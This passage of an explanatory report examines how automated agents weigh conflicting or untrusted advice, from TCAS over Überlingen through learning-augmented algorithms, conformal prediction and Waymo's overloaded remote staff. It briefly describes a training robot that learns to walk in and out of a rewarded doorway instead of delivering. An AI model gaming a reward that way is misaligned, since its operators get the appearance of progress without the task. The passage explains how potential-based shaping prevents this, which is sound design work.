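According to the BFU, the controller's repeated instruction confirmed the Tupolev crew in their decision. But he repeated it without knowing about the TCAS instruction, so the repetition was no evidence against what TCAS had told them. The crew also failed to consider that if TCAS was telling them to climb, it had very probably just told the other crew to descend. The controller's plan had been sound until the Boeing's descent made it dangerous.

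### A rule that both crews have to follow

According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, one airline had trained its pilots to follow the controller in such a conflict, and the other had trained its pilots to follow TCAS. The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent, describing air traffic control as the most important tool for avoiding collisions but prohibiting manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction.

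The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, strengthened its procedures, effective November 2003, to stress that pilots should follow resolution advisories and never manoeuvre against them. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) confirms that pilots must obey them at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise. A resolution advisory is therefore closer to a command than to advice, although the rule the BFU recommended made an exception where obeying would endanger the aircraft.

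It makes sense to rank TCAS first at that moment, because it issues these instructions only when normal separation has failed and, unlike the controller, it coordinates directly with the other aircraft. But much of the benefit depends on both crews obeying. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, reports the risk of a near-collision in simulations from 2006, as a percentage of the risk without TCAS.

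| Model of air traffic | Both crews respond | One responds, old logic | One responds, new logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

TCAS still removes more than half of the risk when only one crew responds, so the rule helps even without full compliance. The exact figures are uncertain, since a separate European team, also using the international model, got 11% where the table has 42.2%. But the system is clearly much less effective when one crew doesn't respond.

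In practice, pilots often don't follow resolution advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots ignored the instruction or flew the opposite way. Compliance was better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Their fuller report (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) adds that some aircraft fly in European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic warnings. The data don't directly measure how much danger this causes, but they do show that crews don't always follow a clear rule.

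### What changed in the equipment

TCAS could already reverse an instruction if a crew flew the wrong way, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height, in the direction that favoured the reversal. Over Überlingen both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists this flaw as a contributory factor there and in a near-collision in Japan in 2001. In Japan, a controller had confused two flights and told the wrong one to descend, and its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS.

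The new logic relaxes the 100-foot condition. It also checks whether its own aircraft is moving as instructed. If not, it predicts the aircraft's path from the observed climb or descent rather than the instructed one. The old logic could keep issuing an instruction that would work only if the crew followed it.

In simulated encounters designed around this problem, the new logic cut near-collisions by 46%. At the lowest altitudes the reduction was only 24%, because instructions come just 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, which leaves little time to detect that a crew isn't complying. Zeitlin and colleagues also found that the old logic would be very slightly safer if more than about 99% of pilots complied, but actual compliance is far lower.

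According to the BFU, an earlier version of the change existed before the accident. Eurocontrol found that it would have reversed the Boeing's instruction in time, provided the crew reacted. The FAA dates the final version, 7.1, to June 2008. European rules required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on older ones by December 2015, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, IFALPA.

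Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster. Those pilots may have been trying to obey, so a rule about which adviser to follow would not have prevented the mistake.

### Ways to settle a conflict

The aviation rule is one of several ways to deal with contradictory guidance.

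| Method | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A source that is better in nearly every conflict, and the same ranking for everyone involved | Another agent uses a different ranking |
| Voting | At least three advisers of similar reliability whose errors are mostly separate | Poor or copied advice outvotes a good adviser |
| Weighting by evidence | Sound estimates of reliability and shared errors, and time to use them | Agents that decide separately choose actions that clash |
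| Stopping until the conflict is resolved | A safe way to wait, and a source of new information | Waiting is dangerous, or nothing new arrives |

If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. But if one is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 82% of the time, so the agent would do better to follow the best adviser alone. Weighting each answer by its adviser's odds of being right has the same effect, because the best adviser's odds are 19 to 1, while the other two have combined odds of only 2.25 to 1 when they agree. An agent that doesn't know how often each adviser is right can weight them by their past errors instead.

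Weighting is less suitable when agents have to coordinate. Suppose each of two crews overrules TCAS independently one time in ten, and flies the opposite way whenever it does. The aircraft will both climb or both descend in 18% of encounters. They could collide even if each crew had a sensible reason for its choice. If the crews share a fixed rule, each can predict what the other will do without asking.

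A rule about which adviser takes priority can be narrow. In aviation, controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS takes priority only once it has issued a resolution advisory. A driverless car could likewise weigh a remote worker's answer in ordinary traffic but always put a police officer's signal first. The remote worker has to know that the signal has overridden their advice, or they may keep repeating an instruction that no longer fits the situation, as the controller in Zurich did.

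A car facing a school bus can usually wait when its advisers disagree, but an airliner can't stop, and the aircraft over Überlingen were closing at more than 360 metres a second. Even for a car, waiting makes sense only if there is reason to expect the disagreement to end. If two remote workers disagree about an image, asking them again about the same image may produce the same disagreement. A new camera angle or a person at the scene would give them new information.

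## Limiting the harm when an adviser's reliability is unknown

An agent needs a record of past advice to learn how reliable an adviser is. A new adviser has no record, and a hostile one may have built a good record on purpose. Some methods therefore assume nothing about the adviser, and the agent follows a rule that limits how much it can lose if the advice is wrong.

### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100. Renting is cheaper if the season lasts under 100 days, and buying on the first day is cheaper if it lasts more than 100.

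A driverless car behind a stopped delivery van has a similar choice. The delay from waiting grows by the minute, while a detour adds a fixed delay of, say, ten minutes. A remote worker's reply that the van is about to leave is equivalent to a forecast of a short season.

Computer scientists judge a rule by its competitive ratio, which is the largest possible ratio of the rule's cost to the best possible cost. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on the 100th. The skier then pays at most 199 when 100 would have been enough, a ratio of about 2.

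Consistency is the worst ratio when the forecast is right, and robustness is the worst ratio however wrong the forecast is. A naive follower has a perfect consistency of 1, but its robustness has no limit. Given a forecast of a short season, it keeps renting, and pays 10,000 if the season lasts 10,000 days.

In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) describe a safer rule, which they credit to Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina. The skier chooses a trust setting h between 0 and 1, where a lower number means more trust. If the forecast is for 100 days or more, the skier buys at the start of day 100 × h. If it is for fewer, the skier buys at the start of day 100 / h. The table shows the results for h = 0.5.

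| Forecast | Day of purchase | Worst ratio if the forecast is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 (the season ends on day 50) |
| Under 100 days | 200 | 1 | 2.99 (the season lasts 200 days or more) |

In general, the rule has a consistency of 1 + h and a robustness of 1 + 1/h. At h = 0.1 these are 1.1 and 11. At h = 1 both are 2, the same as without a forecast.

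Small errors do less harm than large ones. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), gives a further limit on the ratio for this rule of 1 + h + e / ((1 − h) × C), where e is the forecast's error in days and C is the best possible cost. With h = 0.5 and C = 100, a forecast that is wrong by ten days leads to a ratio of at most 1.7.

*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) points out that the rule is still wasteful for some forecasts. After a forecast of a short season, waiting until day 200 to buy has no advantage over buying on day 100. If the forecast is right, the season ends before either date, and if it is wrong, buying on day 100 lowers the worst ratio from 2.99 to 1.99. For the car behind the van, this means waiting ten minutes and then taking the detour, however sure the remote worker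 sounds. The car then loses at most 20 minutes in cases where it could have lost only ten.

A different plan is also better when the forecast is slightly above 100 days. If the forecast is 110 days, the skier can rent for 110 days and buy on day 111. The ratio is then 1.1 if the forecast is right and at most 2.1 if it is wrong, both lower than with buying on day 50.

### Why some trade-off is unavoidable

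Wei and Zhang prove that no fixed rule can avoid the trade-off. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season, and the skier wants a ratio of at most 1.5 if the forecast is right. The skier can then spend no more than 150, so must buy by day 51. If the season ends that day, the skier will have paid 150 when renting would have cost 51, a ratio of 2.94. Buying earlier would make the worst ratio even higher. Waiting to see how long the season lasts doesn't help, because a long season and a short one look the same until the purchase.

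For a purchase price of B, a consistency of 1 + h requires the skier to buy by day hB + 1. If the season ends on the day of purchase, the ratio is at least

1 + (B − 1) / (hB + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/h as B grows.

A skier who chooses at random which day to buy skis can do better on average. For a robustness of 3, the best achievable consistency improves from about 1.5 to about 1.22, but there is still a trade-off between consistency and robustness.

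The robustness guarantee also covers hostile advice. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) presents rules for this case, including ski-rental rules with the best possible trade-off. A hostile adviser who knows when the season will end can still cause the largest loss that the rule allows. With h = 0.5, for example, the adviser could forecast a long season when it will end on day 50. The skier would then pay about three times the lowest possible cost, which is the maximum under this rule.

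Consistency and robustness also do not measure how well a rule performs when advice is nearly right. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that in some problems every rule with the best trade-off between the two is brittle: a tiny error in the forecast can make performance much worse. For example, a seller who expects the price to peak at 100 and waits for exactly 100 will miss the best price if it peaks at 99. A designer may prefer a rule that tolerates small errors, even if its guarantees are slightly worse.

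*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for forecasts that give a set of probabilities instead of a single number. If the skier's extra cost grows only with the square root of the purchase price when the probabilities are right, it can grow faster than the price itself when they are wrong.

### Reports of blocked roads

*Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris, 2022) applies the same approach to route-finding. A traveller knows the map but finds out that a road is blocked only when they reach it. An adviser of unknown reliability reports which roads are blocked.

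Suppose a robot can take a 1 km route or a 4 km route, and one of them is blocked at the far end. The adviser reports that the short one is blocked. If the robot checks the short route first and the adviser is right, it travels 2 km there and back and then 4 km, which is 1.5 times the best possible distance. To guarantee a shorter trip when the adviser is right, the robot has to take the long route immediately. But if the adviser has the routes mixed up, the robot then travels 8 km there and back and another 1 km, which is nine times the best possible distance.

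Under Bampis and colleagues' rule, the robot first chooses ε, the extra distance it will accept when the adviser is right, as a fraction of the shortest possible distance. It tries the shorter routes, even those reported as blocked, but stops before the round trips total ε times the length of the best route that the adviser reports as clear. It then takes this route and returns to the others if this one is blocked. With ε = 0.5 and a long route of 5 km, the robot would check the short one first, because a 2 km round trip is less than half of 5 km.

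If up to k roads are blocked, the rule keeps the ratio below 1 + ε when the reports are right and at most 2k − 1 + 4k/ε when they are wrong. No fixed rule can do better on both. With three blocked roads and ε = 0.5, the limit for wrong reports is 29, while a robot that ignores the adviser and tries the routes from shortest to longest has a worst-case ratio of 7. So even in a simple task, guaranteeing a nearly optimal route when the adviser is right can greatly raise the worst-case ratio when the adviser is wrong.

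### Dropping advice or trusting it blindly

The skier makes one decision from one forecast, but many agents get a suggestion at every step. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) models this with a guide who knows the future and suggests the best action each time. With probability β, an opponent who also knows the future replaces the suggestion with a harmful one. The agent does not know β. Consistency is the agent's performance guarantee when β is 0, and robustness is its guarantee when β is 1.

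The "drop or trust blindly" method starts with an algorithm that works without advice. At each step, the agent follows the suggestion with probability τ, provided that the original algorithm could have chosen the same action. Otherwise the original algorithm chooses. A higher τ means more trust in the advice.

Dallot and colleagues apply this to caching. A computer keeps k pages of data in fast memory, and when the memory is full it has to remove one page to make room for another. The best choice is the page it will need last, which it can't know without advice. Apart from a fixed extra cost, the number of pages it has to load is at most

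min{ 2 / (τ(1 − β)), 2Hₖ / (1 − τβ), k }

times the best possible number, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The table shows this limit for a memory of 100 pages.

| Share of suggestions corrupted (β) | No advice | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 10.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 17.3 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 10.4 | 20.7 | 100 |

With τ = 0.5, the guarantee is better than without advice as long as the opponent corrupts fewer than about 61% of the suggestions. These guarantees are upper limits, so actual performance may be better. They also hold over any stretch of the sequence, so a separate monitor could lower τ if it detected that the guide was getting worse.

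Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow advice does not by itself limit losses, as Zhao and colleagues explain. Suppose a skier tosses a coin once to decide whether to blindly follow a forecast of a short season or ignore it. If the season lasts 10,000 days, the average cost is still about 5,100, when 100 would have been enough. In caching, the agent limits its losses by accepting only suggestions that the original algorithm might have chosen.

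More careful methods can improve on a coin toss between following and ignoring advice. *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (Choo, Jin and Shin, 2025) studies problems such as assigning website visitors to advertisers as they arrive, when each assignment can be split. Its method gives the advice some weight in every assignment. If an agent wants to be sure of 57% of the best possible result however bad the advice is, the method also guarantees 84% of what the advice would achieve, compared with 79% for the coin toss.

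Dallot and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of their model. It treats corruptions as independent, while real mistakes often come in runs. The limit for β = 1 still applies to those runs. The model also counts bad suggestions without measuring how bad they are, so it isn't well suited to a single large decision like ski rental.

The guarantees across the field are also limited to advice in a defined form, such as a number or an action, with a defined measure of error. Zhao and colleagues found no general result that extends them to free-form text from a language model.

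### When near-full trust becomes very expensive

In ski rental, a skier who accepts at most 10% extra cost when the forecast is right risks paying 11 times the best cost when it is wrong. The risk is far greater in some problems, such as the metrical task system, in which an agent moves between states and does tasks. Each move and each task has a cost, and the cost of a task depends on the agent's state. A repair robot deciding where to wait for its next job has a problem of this kind.

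In *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems*, Christianson, Shen and Wierman (2023) describe a method that keeps the agent's cost within 1 + ε times the cost of following the advice and within 2^O(1/ε) times the cost of a safe baseline. The second limit grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and they prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in general.

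*The Price of Near-Perfect Consistency in Online Metric Matching with Predictions* (2026) puts the growth at about e^(2/ε) for small ε, under general assumptions about switching between two plans. That is roughly 55 for ε = 0.5, 22,000 for ε = 0.2 and almost 500 million for ε = 0.1. The corresponding figures for ski rental are 3, 6 and 11.

The likely reason is the cost of changing plans. An agent that must keep its cost close to that of the advice can't leave the advised path until the cost of following it is high. By then the advice may have led the agent far from the baseline, which raises the cost of switching. This fits another result from Christianson and colleagues, that the growth is only polynomial when the distance between any two states is limited. A robot confined to one building is therefore at less risk than one that can be led arbitrarily far away.

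*Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a related problem, the worst-case cost of following bad advice grows exponentially as the agent is required to perform closer to the optimum when advice is good. For some combinations of settings, no fixed rule can achieve the desired performance with good advice (consistency) and also keep any finite limit on the harm from bad advice (robustness). The paper also proves that an agent with no memory cannot benefit from untrusted advice in the general version of this problem. Without a record of what the advice has cost so far, the agent can't tell when to abandon it. In a simpler version, where the agent moves along a line and the costs are convex, memory is unnecessary and the growth is polynomial.

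### Weighting advisers by their past losses

An agent with several advisers can compare their results. After each round, it gives each suggestion a loss between 0 (good) and 1 (bad), and updates the adviser's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss),

where η sets how quickly the agent reacts. In the next round, it follows each adviser with a probability equal to that adviser's share of the total weight.

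When η is 0.69, a mistake with a loss of 1 halves an adviser's weight. If two advisers start with equal weights and the first makes one such mistake while the second makes four, their weights fall to 1/2 and 1/16 of their starting values, and the agent follows the first adviser 89% of the time.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted this kind of rule from earlier work by Littlestone and Warmuth. The agent's regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the adviser who turns out to be best. With M advisers and T rounds,

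expected regret ≤ (ln M)/η + ηT/8,

which is √(T ln M / 2) for the best choice of η. With four advisers, this is at most 26 over 1,000 rounds and 83 over 10,000, so the average regret per round falls from 2.6% of the maximum loss to 0.8%.

The result doesn't depend on how the mistakes arise. In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues likewise analyse yes-or-no predictions without assuming anything about how the sequence arises. The advisers may copy each other, get worse over time or be hostile. An adviser who gives good advice for months and then starts to mislead the agent will cause some losses, but the limit on total regret still holds.

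Partial advisers may have nothing useful to say in some rounds. Researchers call advisers who may stay silent "specialists". In each round, the agent chooses only among those who speak. It updates their weights as before, then rescales those weights so that their total is the same as at the start of the round. Silent advisers keep their weights.

The same limit then applies to each specialist separately, with T counting only the rounds in which that specialist spoke. This would help with the earlier adviser who could see the left corridor but only guessed about the right one. The agent can treat that person as two specialists, one for each corridor, so that bad guesses about the right corridor don't reduce the weight of good reports about the left. But the agent has to choose the categories in advance, and with this method it learns nothing from a specialist's silence.

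Low regret doesn't ensure good results if all the advisers are bad. The agent should therefore include its own plan as one of the advisers, so that in the long run it does almost as well as it would have done alone. This works best when each round is a separate decision. If following one adviser changes the agent's later options, or switching advisers has a penalty, low regret alone doesn't guarantee a good total result.

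The agent also has to know how much loss the suggestions it rejected would have caused. A robot that takes the left corridor may never find out whether the right one was clear. Some versions of the method need only the result of the action the agent took, but they learn more slowly. Finally, the limit applies to the total loss over many rounds, so it doesn't protect the agent from a single disastrous suggestion.

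### Advice during training

An agent that is still learning by trial and error may get advice such as a hint about which places are worth visiting. Giving the agent a bonus for going there is the obvious way to use the hint, but it can change what the agent learns to do. If a robot gets 10 points for completing a delivery and 1 point each time it enters a certain doorway, it may learn to walk in and out of the doorway instead of delivering anything.

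Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The adviser gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Without discounting (γ = 1), a robot that gains 5 points by entering a promising room loses 5 when it leaves for a place with a potential of zero, so going in and out earns nothing.

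Over a whole task, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final state has to have a potential of zero, or its score would be left over. The total depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy, and the policy that was best without the advice is still the best.

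Good advice can speed up learning by steering the agent towards useful states early. If the adviser gives a high score to a dead end, the agent will probably waste time there, but with enough training it can still learn the best route. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so the agent may still not find that policy if training stops too soon or the learning method is poor. Bad advice can also lead to real damage while a robot is learning.

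### Safety checks that can veto an action

Limits on the total amount used make sense for money, time or distance, but not for collisions. To prevent collisions, a designer can add an independent safety check that tests each advised action before the agent carries it out. For example, the check might reject any path that comes within a metre of an obstacle. This doesn't require an estimate of the adviser's reliability.

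Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 advised moves are unsafe, and that the check blocks 99% of unsafe moves but also 5% of safe ones. It would block 99 unsafe moves, miss one, and block 495 safe moves, so five out of six blocked moves would be safe. A stricter check would prevent more accidents but make the agent reject more good advice.

The agent also needs something safe to do after a veto, and stopping isn't always safe. Zhao and colleagues add that a monitor can act only on signals it observes, and only while the agent's action is still reversible. A check that detects a hazard halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre may come too late.

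The most serious gap arises when the check relies on the same mistaken perception as the rest of the system. In the example, suppose 50 of the 100 unsafe moves happen because the car's software failed to detect a cyclist. If the check uses the same list of obstacles, it will approve all 50. Even if it catches 99% of the others, about 50 unsafe moves will get through instead of one. The car in Austin likewise had no independent way to test the remote worker's answer.

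A check that runs on a separate computer will still miss the cyclist if it receives the same faulty list. A check that uses a different sensor, such as radar instead of a camera, is more likely to detect the cyclist, although heavy rain or a parked truck might hide the cyclist from both. Engineers can use simulation to test whether a check depends on the software's list of obstacles. They delete a cyclist from the list but leave the cyclist in the raw sensor data. If the check then approves a path through the cyclist, it is relying on the list whose errors it was supposed to catch.

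## When to ask for advice, and how to put the question

Weights, limits and safety checks apply to advice an agent has already received. An agent that gets advice only on request can protect itself earlier, by asking only when an answer is likely to be worth the trouble. This also saves time for the adviser, who may have many other agents to help.

### What a question is worth

An agent should ask a question if it expects the answer to improve its decision by more than the question costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the improvement as

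value of asking = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. V(b) is the result the agent expects from its best action under its present belief b, and V(b_y) is the same thing after it has heard y.

The earlier robot is 70% sure of the left corridor, and asking the 80% adviser raises its chance of success to 80%. If a blocked corridor delays the robot by two minutes, the advice saves 12 seconds on average, so a question that takes 20 seconds isn't worth asking. If the delay is ten minutes, the advice saves a minute on average and the robot should ask. An adviser who is right 60% of the time isn't worth asking in either case, because the answer would never change the robot's choice.

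The robot is equally confident in all of these cases, so a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 75%" would make it ask in all of them or in none. Dong and colleagues compared confidence thresholds with weighing the value of each question, using language models that estimated their own beliefs and predicted the user's likely answers. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. With 0.01 points deducted per question, weighing the value of each question scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all their tasks and per-question deductions, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 cases.

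Because the method evaluates only the next question, an agent can stop asking too early. One or two of the 60% advisers can't change the robot's decision, but if three independent ones all say "right", it should switch. A robot that always consults three succeeds 72% of the time. A robot using this method would never ask the first adviser, because that answer alone can't change its decision.

A bigger problem is that an agent has to notice that it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary information from tasks and let language-model agents decide whether to ask for it. The leading models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. They typically failed by asking nothing and delivering something plausible but wrong. A 32-billion-parameter model got better at both asking and finishing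 tasks after training with a reward based on how many gaps it asked about and how many of its questions were relevant.

### Paying for advice in Tag and RockSample

Asmar and Kochenderfer treated asking for advice as one of the agent's possible actions, so the agent plans its questions along with its moves. In Tag, asking a question takes a turn. The table gives the average reward per game, with the number of questions in brackets.

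| Agent | Random adviser (λ = 0) | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.77 (0) | −10.77 (0) | −10.77 (0) |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −11.95 (2.25) | −10.77 (1.70) | −9.16 (1.27) |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −15.01 (21.57) | −11.74 (9.17) | −7.34 (3.53) |
| Learns λ, assuming it is constant | −11.28 (0.33) | −11.01 (5.29) | −7.36 (3.22) |
| Learns λ, allowing for change | −12.64 (5.75) | −11.09 (6.37) | −7.41 (3.04) |

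The agent that assumed its adviser was good asked a random adviser about six times as often as a good one, probably because random answers contradict each other and leave the agent unsure, so it asks again. Its games with the random adviser lasted 85 steps on average, compared with 35 for an agent that never asked.

The agent that learned λ soon stopped asking the random adviser. It asked 0.33 questions per game, or about five over a 15-game series, mostly near the start. It still scored half a point per game less than an agent that never asked, because it had to ask some questions to find out that the adviser was useless. The agent that allowed for change in the adviser scored even lower, because it kept checking whether the adviser had improved.

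The poor adviser was worth listening to when its suggestions didn't use up turns. When each suggestion took a turn, even an agent that knew the adviser's true λ gained nothing overall from asking.

In RockSample(8,4), where each question deducted a point, the agents that learned λ never asked. Not asking was sensible when the adviser was bad. An agent that wrongly assumed λ = 5 asked a random adviser only 2.5 questions per game, but its score fell from 10.2 to 3.2. The deductions explain at most 2.5 points of that loss, so most of it came from acting on the answers. With a good adviser, the same agent scored 11.5. The learning agents missed this gain because an agent that never asks can't discover that its adviser is good. A designer could avoid this problem by testing advisers beforehand and giving the agent a better starting estimate.

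A designer can also cap the number of questions to protect the adviser from overload. The agent then tracks how many it has left and plans when to use them. In Tag, agents allowed one question per game did slightly better than agents without advice when the adviser was good, but worse when the adviser's quality dropped.

### Asking when more than one option remains

An agent needs good probabilities to decide whether a question is worth asking, but language models are often overconfident. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold for asking from past cases with known answers, instead of relying on the model's own confidence.

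A robot receives an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

To set the threshold, the designers choose an acceptable error rate, say 15%. They collect example tasks, 99 for instance, and record the probability the model gave to the correct option in each. The fifteenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. If it is 20%, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives at least 20%. With the plastic bowl at 55% and the metal bowl at 35%, two options remain, and the robot asks which one to use. If only one option remains, the robot goes ahead without asking.

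If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its correct option survives the cutoff at least 85% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. This is because that option's probability is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, and the robot drops the option only if it ranks among the lowest 15. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cutoff so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its least certain step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task.

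They compared the method with a simpler one that adds up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the total passes a threshold. They tuned this threshold so both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

| Method | Sorting food: right plan | Sorting food: task completed | Sorting food: steps with help | Kitchen: right plan | Kitchen: task completed | Kitchen: tasks with help |
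|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 58% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% | 72% | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The targets were 75% for sorting food and 85% for the kitchen, so the robot chose the right plan about as often as the method guaranteed. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the helper has more work to do. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the method reached the kitchen target in tests without the physical robot, but it had to ask for help in 86% of tasks.

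The guarantee of success also assumes that the helper always answers correctly. If the kitchen helper got one answer in ten wrong, the share of right plans would fall from 87% to about 81%, below the target. An adviser with a partial view could easily be wrong that often. The method doesn't account for the stakes either. It gives confusing two identical mugs the same weight as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, and it has the agent ask whenever two options remain, even if they would work almost equally well.

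Later work addresses some of these problems. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) recalibrates while the robot is in use, even though the expert gives feedback only occasionally and may change over time. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model for use with conformal prediction, so fewer options remain after the cutoff and the robot asks for help less often.

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because its arm couldn't always carry out the plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by having the robot predict the outcomes of several movements it could make, then adding the option "none of the above". If several outcomes pass the cutoff, the instruction is unclear and the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot can't do the task, so it asks a person to guide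 its arm and later learns from that correction.

With this method, people intervened for 6% of the time when a robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. The figure was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as a single step of intervention, which favours a method that asks questions. They also found that telling the model to reason step by step made it classify nearly everything as ambiguous, so it sometimes asked almost every time. They got better results by having the model list what the user might mean before it judged the options.

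### Many agents, one person

When several agents share an adviser, a question can be worth asking for one agent and still be a bad use of the adviser's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several software agents that work for the same person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can look for in old records or ask the person for.

Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If every earlier search has failed, the second has a 21% chance, the third 14%, and the fourth 8%.

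Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent does that work. The agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

The paper also proves that no method that scores each agent's question separately can always rank the questions optimally, because the best question to answer next depends on all the others waiting. Its own method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed.

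### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and some cars blocked the road while waiting for an answer.

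According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic.

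KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they appear to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. The consequences were still serious. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

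### Why a shared cause swamps the staff

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars. It hasn't published how often the cars ask for help or how long an answer takes, so the values used for both here are invented. If each car asks once every half hour and each answer takes a worker 30 seconds, requests arrive at 100 a minute and keep 50 workers busy on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, the other 20 workers are enough to cover chance peaks, and only about one request in 200 has to wait, according to a standard queueing formula.

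Now the power fails in an area with 600 cars, and each one requests confirmation after every five minutes of driving. These cars send 120 requests a minute and the other 2,400 still send 80, but the workers can answer only 140. The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute at first, and levels off only because waiting cars send no new requests. By then each car waits about 3.7 minutes for an answer, and more than 500 cars are standing still. About half of these are outside the blackout, perhaps in other cities, but have to wait because they rely on the same workers.

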